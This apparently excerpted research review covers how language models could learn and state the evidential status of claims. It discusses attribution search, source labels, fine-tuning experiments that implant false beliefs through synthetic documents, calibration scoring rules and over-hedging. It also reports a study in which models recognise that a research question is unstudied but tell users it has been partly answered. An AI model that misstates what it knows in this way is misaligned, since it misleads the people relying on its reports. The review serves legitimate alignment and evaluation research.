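When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system showed web pages containing the same words, along with links to the originals. For a scientific claim, a reader could follow such a link to see whether the page is a preprint or a journal article. Software could also check retraction records for the paper.

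Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove what caused the answer and isn't evidence that the answer is true. If a model wrote "daily capsule boosts memory", the search might find hundreds of news reports and show ten of them, but not the preprint or the failed replication. If the model paraphrased the preprint, the search might find no long match. The method also requires the complete training data, which leading companies don't release, though they could run such a search themselves.

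Tracing reworded claims is harder. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) had three language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about things that don't exist, then continued the training of nine other models on them. It then asked questions plainly and in four disguised forms, and tested whether various methods could find the article behind each answer. The best ordinary search method placed a correct source among its top ten results 37.3% of the time. A ranking program trained for the task, which could also draw on the model's activations, did so 52.2% of the time.

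The collection included decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. They are a good test because a document can resemble an answer without supporting it. For example, a report of the failed supplement trial shares most of its vocabulary with the original preprint, so a search based on resemblance could easily return the report as the source of the claim it contradicts. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier searched only a few thousand articles, and a real corpus contains many more near matches.

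### Labels for status instead of documents

It would often be enough for a reader of the supplement answer to learn that the claim comes from an unreviewed preprint and that the model saw only the abstract, even if the answer doesn't give the preprint's title. A developer could therefore replace document identifiers with short labels that many documents share.

| Text in the supplement example | Possible label |
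|---|---|
| Preprint | preprint, full text, 2024 |
| Abstract on its own | preprint, abstract only, 2024 |
| Journal article | peer reviewed, full text, 2025 |
| News report | news, based on one study, 2025 |
| Failed replication | replication, no effect found, full text, 2026 |

Publication records could supply much of this automatically, but not the links between a study and its replications. The software that prepares the training text can record whether it has the full paper.

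Shared labels should be easier to learn than identifiers, partly because there are far fewer of them. The four scholarly sources in the Common Pile hold about 12.8 million documents, so picking out one takes about 24 yes-or-no choices. Combining six levels of checking with "full text" or "abstract only" gives 12 possible labels, and picking out one takes at most four choices. The model would also see each label on about a million documents on average, but each identifier on only one.

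*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) comes closest to such a scheme. It labels each document by its source (10 options, such as "academic" or "media"), its type of content (11 options, such as "news" or "review"), and how long its information is likely to stay valid (4 options, from "ephemeral" to "evergreen"). A small language model assigned the labels from the text and its web address, and it agreed with larger models on about 82% of sources, 83% of content types and 76% of validity ratings. Such error rates would be a serious problem for a label such as "retracted", which should be taken from a record rather than guessed by a model.

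KoCo raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.4 to 53.5. Shared categories may not account for all of the gain, because the labelling instructions also called for the site's domain name and a description of the content. On a test of common misconceptions, the model scored 40.4% when the prompt began with a label for an official FAQ and 34.8% with one for personal opinion on social media. These labels differed in all three respects, so the gap can't be attributed to the source alone. Li, Cai and Shen did not ask the model to name the source of anything it knew, and they left the labels out of the training loss.

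The work on identifiers suggests how to train a model to state a label. The label should follow the claims it applies to and be included in the loss, so that the model practises producing it. A label could also stay before the text as context. The developer would then add restatements of each claim with its label, as Huang and colleagues did with titles, and finally fine-tune the model on questions that mention no paper. This training may not harm the model's general performance, since Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that learning to predict a three-level quality score after the text slightly improved benchmark scores.

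Some of the added text would have to combine documents. A model trained on the five texts separately could correctly answer "preprint", "peer reviewed" or "news" when asked about the supplement, but none of these answers gives the status of the claim. Huang and colleagues' most useful training examples drew on several related documents. An equivalent here would be "One trial with 40 participants found a small gain, and a trial with 400 found none", followed by both trials' labels.

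Having few categories also makes it easier for a model to succeed without remembering anything. It could learn that a certain layout usually means a preprint and that short texts without methods are abstracts. Such guesses would often be right, and they might be good enough for "abstract only". They would fail for retractions, because a retracted paper usually reads the same as it did before the journal withdrew it. The model would have to remember each retraction separately, though this would still be easier than remembering each paper's title.

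## Whether source labels change what a model believes

A model trained on labelled text might correctly say, when asked, that a claim about a supplement comes from an unreviewed preprint, but still include the supplement in a daily plan for a forgetful 70-year-old as if the claim were settled. Remembering a label and giving the claim less weight are separate abilities, so a developer who wants the model to discount weakly supported claims has to test whether it does.

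Here a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it acts as if the claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a model on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asking it to write code for a smart oven and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. They also had a second model argue against the claim. Direct questions alone would miss a lot, since in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models that answered a factual question correctly didn't always make the decision that followed from it.

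### Two tags with different track records

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) obtained an encouraging result in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first posted in 2023. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with made-up aliases such as "xyz". Definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" linked an alias to a name, with a tag ("qwerty") at the front. The two main tags were random strings, so the model could not have learned their meanings beforehand.

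1. In the first stage, Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on definitions and on separate questions and answers. Definitions with tag A were always right: one text linked xyz to Cleopatra, and another gave xyz's occupation as queen. Definitions with tag B were always wrong: one text linked abc to Socrates, and another placed abc in the UK.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. Tag A linked bgn to Darwin, and tag B linked qwe to Curie. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
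3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition, whichever tag the definition carried.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried tag A than about those with the other tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked for the person's name. The model had learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tags affected only how much it used the definitions elsewhere. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

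The effect grew as the tags better predicted whether a definition was right. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the model ignored the tags. When 95% of the definitions with tag A were right and 95% of those with tag B were wrong, the model relied on the tags more than on the evidence, absorbing wrong definitions with tag A more strongly than right ones with tag B. A model that had learned to trust "peer reviewed" this much might absorb the Cureus sentence about bixonimania more readily than one from a sound preprint.

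Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a similar pattern with named sources. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

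| How often TechNews matched the unattributed text | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This experiment tested only whether the model could recall the more reliable source's description. Early tests of whether the model would also behave as that source described were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) attributes both sets of results to the model inferring a source's reliability from how well that source's statements fit the rest of the training data.

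In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for names, the model did better on aliases with the new tag than on those with tag A. The first stage may therefore have taught the model to discount tag B more than to trust tag A. The researchers don't know why the model did better with the new tag, and when they combined the two stages, it did better with tag A.

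### How a tag can affect learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text specifies how a small change to each of the model's weights would change that loss. Training on a definition moves the weights a small step against the definition's gradient, g_d. This also changes the loss on a related question, whose gradient is g_q, by approximately

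change in the question's loss = −η (g_d · g_q)

where η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition's words and its answer hardly changes.

The hypothesis is that the first stage left the model with weights at which a definition's gradient was more like the gradients of its questions if the definition had tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this on the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on them, and found that the gradients had higher cosine similarity for definitions with tag A.

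Earlier research suggests why this might happen. Training in small batches favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as batches get larger. The effect of the tags also weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But the model's accuracy fell overall in those runs, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not consider the explanation proven.

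To test whether the model stores each tag and checks it when answering, the researchers trained linear probes to identify, from the model's activations as it processed a question, which tag had come with the alias. The probes failed for definitions in the standard order, so the model had apparently learned less from definitions with tag B without keeping a usable record of the reason. A model like this might give the supplement claim a suitably low probability but be unable to tell the reader that the claim comes from a preprint. That would suit people who want probabilities better than people who want models to state evidential status.

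The tag's effect depends on its position. When the tag came between the alias and the name, the probes succeeded, and the tag still affected learning. It had no effect on questions about names when it came last, and a weaker effect on other questions, probably because the model predicted the name before reaching the tag. In the experiments on recalling sources, labels worked better after the claims, so a developer who wants a label to affect both memory and belief may have to put it in both places.

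### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested much plainer labels on a much larger model, with discouraging results. To implant a false claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the combined set. Their 24 claims ranged from plausible reports of recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

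They then repeated the training with markers that identified the text as false.

| Marker on the training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| A notice that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Reduced only for egregious claims |
| The same notice, with a summary of the story and the parts that are false | Reduced only for egregious claims |
| A notice calling it "a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Reduced only for egregious claims |
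| A falsity notice in a chat transcript | Reduced only for egregious claims |
| An instruction to pretend the claim is true, at the top of a document | Prevented for egregious claims, partly reduced for others |
| An instruction to pretend the claim is true, at the start of a chat | Prevented for all claims |

When Slocum and colleagues asked whether the marked documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the documents as false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as obviously artificial, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Recognising spin and fan fiction in a prompt likewise did little to stop models from relying on them.

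Subtler signs of credibility mattered even less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing, and this made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer institutional sources when the competing statements are in the prompt, but this preference may not affect what a model learns during training.

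A warning after training did not help much either. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, its belief in the claim fell only slightly. The warning didn't identify the claim, whereas a retraction notice would. Giving a reasoning model more time to think had almost no effect.

The instruction to pretend worked best when the training text consisted of conversations. Each one began with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This prompt contained the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. The researchers trained the model to answer on that basis, but when they removed the system prompt, it no longer believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays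 a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

Instructing a model to pretend would be an awkward way to train it on preprints. Most preprints aren't false, and a developer wants the model to learn from them with some caution, but the instruction could stop it from learning the findings at all.

The experiment was also an extreme case, because tens of thousands of documents all supported one claim. Models typically began to believe the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Few preprints get that much attention, although a popular health claim easily could. A label might work better on a claim that appears in only a few documents, but these experiments did not test that.

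### What contradictory documents teach

Contradictions between unlabelled documents can also show that a claim is doubtful. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. The models showed a modest preference for the right solutions when the errors were random, but not when a single false rule produced them. The revised version of the study gives more detail on which errors survive.

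Part of the advantage of a correct answer comes from the way wrong answers split the vote. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right and the other half are divided equally among ten different wrong answers. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right answer wins every head-to-head comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore measured

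share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible wrong answers)

which is 50% for such a model, however many wrong answers there are. In the largest of the original models, the correct solution beat the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs but had a share of only 59.0%.

Vote splitting still helps a user, who normally sees just one answer. When Krestnikov had these models write out their most likely solutions, those trained on random errors got 52.8% of the problems right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule.

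Krestnikov then tested whether it matters if a model can predict the error. In one version of these corpora, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how far off each wrong product was, so a model could learn the pattern. In others, the amount was random or followed a rule too complicated for the models to learn. The table gives results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on problems not in their training data.

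| What determined the error | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| A rule too complicated to learn | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| The last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| One false rule for every problem of a type | 49.3% to 50.7% |

(Krestnikov ran the third version only on the two smallest models.)

A likely reason is that learning to multiply helps a model predict the correct solutions to thousands of problems, while learning a random error helps it predict only one. Learning an error that follows a pattern also helps across many problems. Krestnikov originally argued that models prefer the set of answers with the shortest description, but withdrew the claim that this preference grows with the length of the false description after better controls failed to support it. The share in the fourth row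 may be low because the models favoured the false pattern, or only because they were less confident in the right answer. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern produced.

In science, independent mistakes in different laboratories resemble random errors, while mistakes with a common cause resemble a consistent rule. One such cause is journals' preference for positive results, which makes "the supplement worked" a good prediction of what the next paper on supplements will report.

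Frequency matters a great deal for consistent errors. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors were less damaging. With four of them for each correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36.1%, well above the 20% that frequency alone would give. Mathematics problems are at best a rough guide to how a model would treat the five texts about the memory supplement, but these results give little reason to think that training would favour the failed replication because it is the better study.

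A finding that many papers repeat and nobody has tried to replicate is a harder case. Each repetition adds to the claim's frequency, and no document contradicts it. Adding more text on other subjects may not weaken the claim. *Misinformation Without Triggers* trained models on false capital cities, then on text that left those countries out. In the main experiment, the number of prompts that produced a false answer rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after the second stage. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers, but nobody knows the truth about an unreplicated finding, so a developer can truthfully add only that nobody has checked it.

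### Whether the label had predicted anything

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' meaningless tags changed what a model absorbed, while Slocum and colleagues' explicit warnings mostly didn't. This may be because the tags, during the first stage of training, predicted whether a definition would agree with other training text. The warnings appeared on every document about the claim, and nothing else in the training data showed that claims with such a warning were wrong, so a model could predict the text just as well without taking them into account.

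This is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, including model size and the number of documents per claim, but several results fit it. Tags that were right half the time had no effect, and the effect grew with their reliability. The model also readily absorbed definitions with a new tag, which suggests that it accepts text by default and discounts it only after its label has proved unreliable.

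Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide indirect evidence that source labels can change what a model believes. They fine-tuned a model on documents that each followed a tag containing a false fact, and the document always took that fact for granted. They also included documents about true facts to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions. The original model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, because the model had learned that the tag reliably predicted the text after it. Because the tag was in the prompt during the test, the experiment doesn't show how a label affects claims that a model learns in training.

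The instruction to pretend also fits, though less neatly. Chat models have had a lot of practice following system prompts, so by the time Slocum and colleagues used one, the models had seen many replies that matched their system prompts. They had seen far fewer ordinary documents that followed an instruction at the top, and an instruction placed there worked only partly.

The main problem with this explanation is that plain warnings also have a track record. Models have read many pages in which "this is false" comes before a claim that other pages contradict. If a track record were enough, Slocum and colleagues' notices should have reduced belief in plausible claims at least a little. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test of this, skipping the first stage and using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned names better from "is", but the wording made no difference on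 questions about facts such as where the person lived. A model's understanding of a warning may only weakly affect what it learns from the labeled text, so a developer might have to build the label's track record in the same training run and format.

A direct test would use many claims whose truth is already known. It would pair claims marked "retracted" or "failed to replicate" with text that contradicts them, and claims marked "replicated" with text that agrees. The developer would then add new claims with the same labels and no other information, and check whether the label changed how much the model acted on them. SCORE's 274 replicated or unreplicated claims might be enough for a first attempt, since Sutradhar and Roger got a large effect from 100 facts. However, they used hundreds of documents for each fact.

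Labels that only help a model predict a document's words may not be enough to change what it believes. The web addresses that sped up training in Fan and colleagues' experiments could have helped the model predict a page's words by revealing the page's style and subject, without indicating whether other documents support its claims.

How reliable a label's claims look to a model also depends on the other training documents, which may be wrong. Many papers still cite retracted work as if it were sound. If a model trains on a paper correctly labelled "retracted" and then on fifty articles that repeat its finding, it could learn that claims with that label are usually right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern that an unreliable source can look reliable when it matches conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings. A developer would therefore also need to label the articles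 that depend on the retracted paper, or add enough text correcting them.

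## Training models to state the status they recognise

A model can recognise that a claim is weakly supported, and even give it less weight, without telling the reader. The reporting gap is the difference between how often a model recognises a claim's status when asked separately and how often it states that status in an ordinary answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) measured this gap in November 2026 for one kind of status, whether anyone has already studied a research question. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

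Readers of the supplement claim would want to know whether anyone has tried to repeat the trial. That is more like knowing whether a question has been studied than knowing how a paper was published or checked.

### Ordinary answers and separate judgements

Zyskind took the questions from highly rated papers accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. None of the papers had a public version before July 2026, so they appeared after the models' training. Reviewers accepted them as new work, which is good evidence that nobody had answered the questions earlier.

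1. The model receives an ordinary request from someone who is about to start a project and asks whether the question "has already been studied". It searches arXiv for papers from before the conference deadline and replies freely.
2. In a fresh session, the same model receives the papers it found and must answer yes or no. It also gives a probability that someone has studied the question.
3. Two AI models label the ordinary answer "studied", "open" or "hedged" without knowing which system wrote it. "Hedged" includes answers that call the question partly studied, and answers that call it open but describe earlier work as having done most of it.

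The gap is the percentage of "no" judgements minus the percentage of "open" answers.

| System | Judged the question unstudied | Stated this plainly | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One research question was whether a model can predict what personal information someone will share from a handful of that person's past decisions. Asked whether this had already been studied, GPT-6 Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." It cited a paper that tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When asked separately, it answered no and gave a 30% probability that the question had been studied.

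Part of the gap may come from the format, because a yes-or-no question leaves no room for "partly". But the systems also misdescribed papers they cited in their ordinary answers. In 43 cases across these 40 questions, they described a cited paper as answering the question or nearly answering it. An independent check found that 34 of those papers differed from the question in several important ways. When the systems checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions.

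The systems had much less trouble reporting that someone had studied a question. They stated this plainly 88% to 100% of the time when Zyskind supplied the paper that answered it. One possible reason is that a single overlooked paper is enough to refute "nobody has studied this". If so, models may also have more trouble stating that nobody has replicated a trial than reporting a retraction, but Zyskind did not test either.

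The systems were worse at hedging when the prompt included a different paper on the same topic instead of the original. On open questions adapted from published ones, the hedging rate fell from 61% with the original paper to 33% with the replacement. The drop was smaller when a model remembered the original paper.

More capable models had larger gaps between the status they recognised and the status they stated. Across 22 models that read the same papers, general capability correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of the separate judgements and at 0.81 with the gap. Better judgement explains some of the larger gap, since a model that mistakes open questions for studied ones has little to leave out. But it can't explain why more capable models were also less likely to say plainly that a question was open (a correlation of −0.75).

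These models could already judge a claim's evidential status, so most of the problem was in how they wrote their answers. The models in Tayebi Arasteh's study, by contrast, graded clinical evidence no better than chance even when asked directly.

### Building the answer from the judgement

To address this, Zyskind had software assemble the answer from a template. The answer first gives the model's separate judgement, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, using the model's own check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. For Astra, the share of answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems read the same papers, it rose from 52% to 92%.

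Asking models to state their judgement first helped much less. The opening sentence agreed with the separate judgement 91% of the time, but clear reporting rose only from 52% to 63%. This was because the models then described earlier work in a way that made the question sound partly answered. A developer who rewarded only a correct first sentence could easily get the same result.

The template repeats any mistake in the judgement. When Claude Fable read the shared papers, it wrongly classed 18% of the questions as studied, and its rebuilt answers repeated those errors. Checking only abstracts caused other mistakes. In a test that included questions with known answers, Astra kept the paper that answered the question in 73% of its answers when it checked only abstracts, and in all of them when it read full texts.

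It is also unclear how much the clearer answers would help researchers. Zyskind asked AI models to read the answers and say what they would advise someone planning the project. When an answer didn't plainly call the question open, the models advised explaining what the project would add in 84% of cases, compared with 23% when it did. Rebuilding the answers reduced the overall rate of this advice from 70% to 39% for one pair of models, but only from 52% to 49% for another.

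Zyskind did not train any models. A developer could use rebuilt answers as training examples, or reward ordinary answers for agreeing with the model's separate judgement. The second method would teach consistency, so if the model wrongly classified a paper as sound, training would make its answers state that error more clearly. Where an outside record exists, as it does for many retractions, the developer should reward agreement with that record.

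### Scoring a stated probability

A model often can't be sure of a claim, and training should then reward it for expressing the right amount of doubt. A proper scoring rule does this by giving the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single claim, it is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

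Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. A model that states 90% has an expected score of

0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41

A model that states 50% scores 0.25 whichever way the claim turns out. More generally, if the true probability is q,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the claim is, and the model can't change it. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, which is 0.16 if the model states 90% here.

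Other plausible rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, then for a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so training on that rule would teach the model to sound certain.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence in it. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

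Some proper scoring rules would fail when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an answer with an even chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 points on average but loses 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0, so the model would do better to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose.

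Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small and now old model, on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. Calibration error here is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
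| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on other kinds of questions, while adding the Brier score to the reward roughly halved the original calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. A later paper, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), notes that Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that a model could in theory exploit, but found no concrete evidence that it did.

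### Calibration and discrimination in biology

Igoe and colleagues applied this kind of training to their task of judging biological hypotheses from related experimental results. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, released in October 2026, contains about 96,000 hypotheses.

They trained three versions of Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Two stated a probability p, one immediately and the other after reasoning, and received the reward 1 − (p − outcome)². The third was a classifier that produced a number instead of text and was trained on the logarithmic score. In the table, ranking is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one.

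| Model | Brier score | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, before training | 0.297 | 70% | 0.270 |
| Trained Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.193 | 77% | 0.032 |
| Trained Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | 0.033 |
| Trained Qwen3, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.066 |

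The two frontier models ranked hypotheses about as well as the trained models that gave written answers, so their main problem was the scale of their probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities with a simple formula fitted to known outcomes improved Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200. That correction requires past outcomes from the same field, which a developer may not have.

Igoe and colleagues then trained classifiers on two of the three areas of biology and tested each on the third. These classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration achieved by a classifier trained on all three areas. They kept almost none (−7% to 10%) of the improvement in discrimination, the ability to separate likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. A model trained this way on drug experiments might be suitably cautious about food supplements in general but unable to tell which supplement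 claims deserve the most doubt.

Even the transfer of calibration may be partly an artefact. Igoe and colleagues made half of the hypotheses in every area true, so a model could seem well calibrated in a new area just by keeping its estimates closer to 50%. Its calibration might not carry over to a field where 20% of claims are true. The Brier scores in the three unfamiliar areas were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, and only one of these is better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

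EDB-Bio doesn't include information for models about how a result was published or checked. A developer could add "preprint" or "failed to replicate" to the evidence and use the scoring rule to train the model on later outcomes, so that it learns how much weight each status deserves. But scoring a probability that the model gives when asked separately wouldn't necessarily make it report the status in an ordinary answer. Zyskind's systems already gave good judgements when asked separately, so the training would also have to reward what the model writes in ordinary answers.

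### Why tests discourage stated doubt

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this keeps models guessing, because developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer. But more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

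Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

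Kalai and colleagues showed how grading affects which methods look useful by testing a simple safeguard on four frontier models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard, even though it reduced errors. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

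This experiment didn't train models under different grading rules, so it can't show how much of their overconfidence comes from grading. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from training, where moderate rewards for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models.

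A model can state a claim's evidential status and still answer the question. If the expected answer to the supplement question is "no", a model that writes "No, a trial with 400 people found no effect" gets the same point as one that writes only "no". Ordinary grading therefore doesn't reward the model for mentioning the trial, but usually doesn't penalise it either. Tests that require a single correct answer also tend to leave out unsettled claims, for which status matters most.

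### Hedging that the evidence doesn't call for

Rewarding models for expressing doubt can also make them express too much of it. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of findings more often than it raised it. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. The papers predated ChatGPT, so people had written the originals without its help.

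Liao and colleagues counted "ungrounded qualifications", sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the text the model received. They also tracked whether each revision softened the authors' claims or took them back, for example by stating that the results did not establish them.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Claims softened | Claims taken back |
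|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

The models' use of these qualifications depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added more of them than the authors had used. When asked for scientific accuracy, Astra reached about 80% of its level when asked to prepare for peer review. A request to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most qualifications.

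A model that sees one paragraph can't know what the rest of the paper supports, so two doctoral students checked revisions against the full papers. They looked at 58 claims from Astra's revisions, most of which it had apparently withdrawn. Both students considered 28 of its changes justified and 10 unnecessary. They also checked 60 qualifications added by three models, and both considered only 16 of the 60 justified. Both judged 3 wrong and 36 redundant, meaning that a careful reader would have learned nothing new from those 36.

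AI reviewers nevertheless rewarded the hedges. They preferred revisions that addressed a reviewer's concerns to ones that were only polished. When another model deleted only the qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though some of this drop may reflect other content lost in the deletion. Four human readers found Astra's hedged paragraphs harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain, but understood both versions equally well. This sample is too small to show how readers in general would react.

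This is a warning for any developer who uses an AI grader to reward "appropriate caution", because the model may learn to add hedges that raise its score but tire readers. Liao and colleagues could not tell which part of training had caused the habit. A safer reward would credit a qualification only if it names a real limitation of the evidence.

### Three answers about the supplement

Suppose a model has read all five texts about the memory supplement, including the failed replication, and someone asks whether it works.

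| Answer | Effect of the failed replication on the answer | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| "It may improve memory, but more research is needed." | None needed | Almost nothing |
| "There is about a 10% chance that it improves memory." | Lowers the number from about 50% | The number, against the outcomes of many similar claims |
| "One trial with 40 adults over 60 found a small gain in word recall, but a replication with 400 found none." | Adds the second half | Each study's type, size and result, against the papers |

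The vague hedge is the easiest answer to learn and the least useful. A model could give it for nearly any supplement, before or after the replication, and the hedge can't be scored with a scoring rule because it contains no number.

The Brier score can grade the second answer. Stating 10% earns a penalty of 0.01 if the supplement doesn't work and 0.81 if it does. But the grader has to know whether the supplement works, and most scientific claims are unsettled. EDB-Bio also suggests that training on other fields might not teach the model which supplements to doubt.

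The third answer is the most practical of the three to train because a grader can check it against the papers without knowing whether the supplement works. But a grader that checks only what the model wrote would give full marks to "One trial with 40 adults found a small gain", even if the model left out a large failed replication. The reward must therefore also penalise important omissions. It should penalise leaving out the replication much more than leaving out the word "preprint", because a large failed replication should lower a reader's confidence far more than a lack of peer review.

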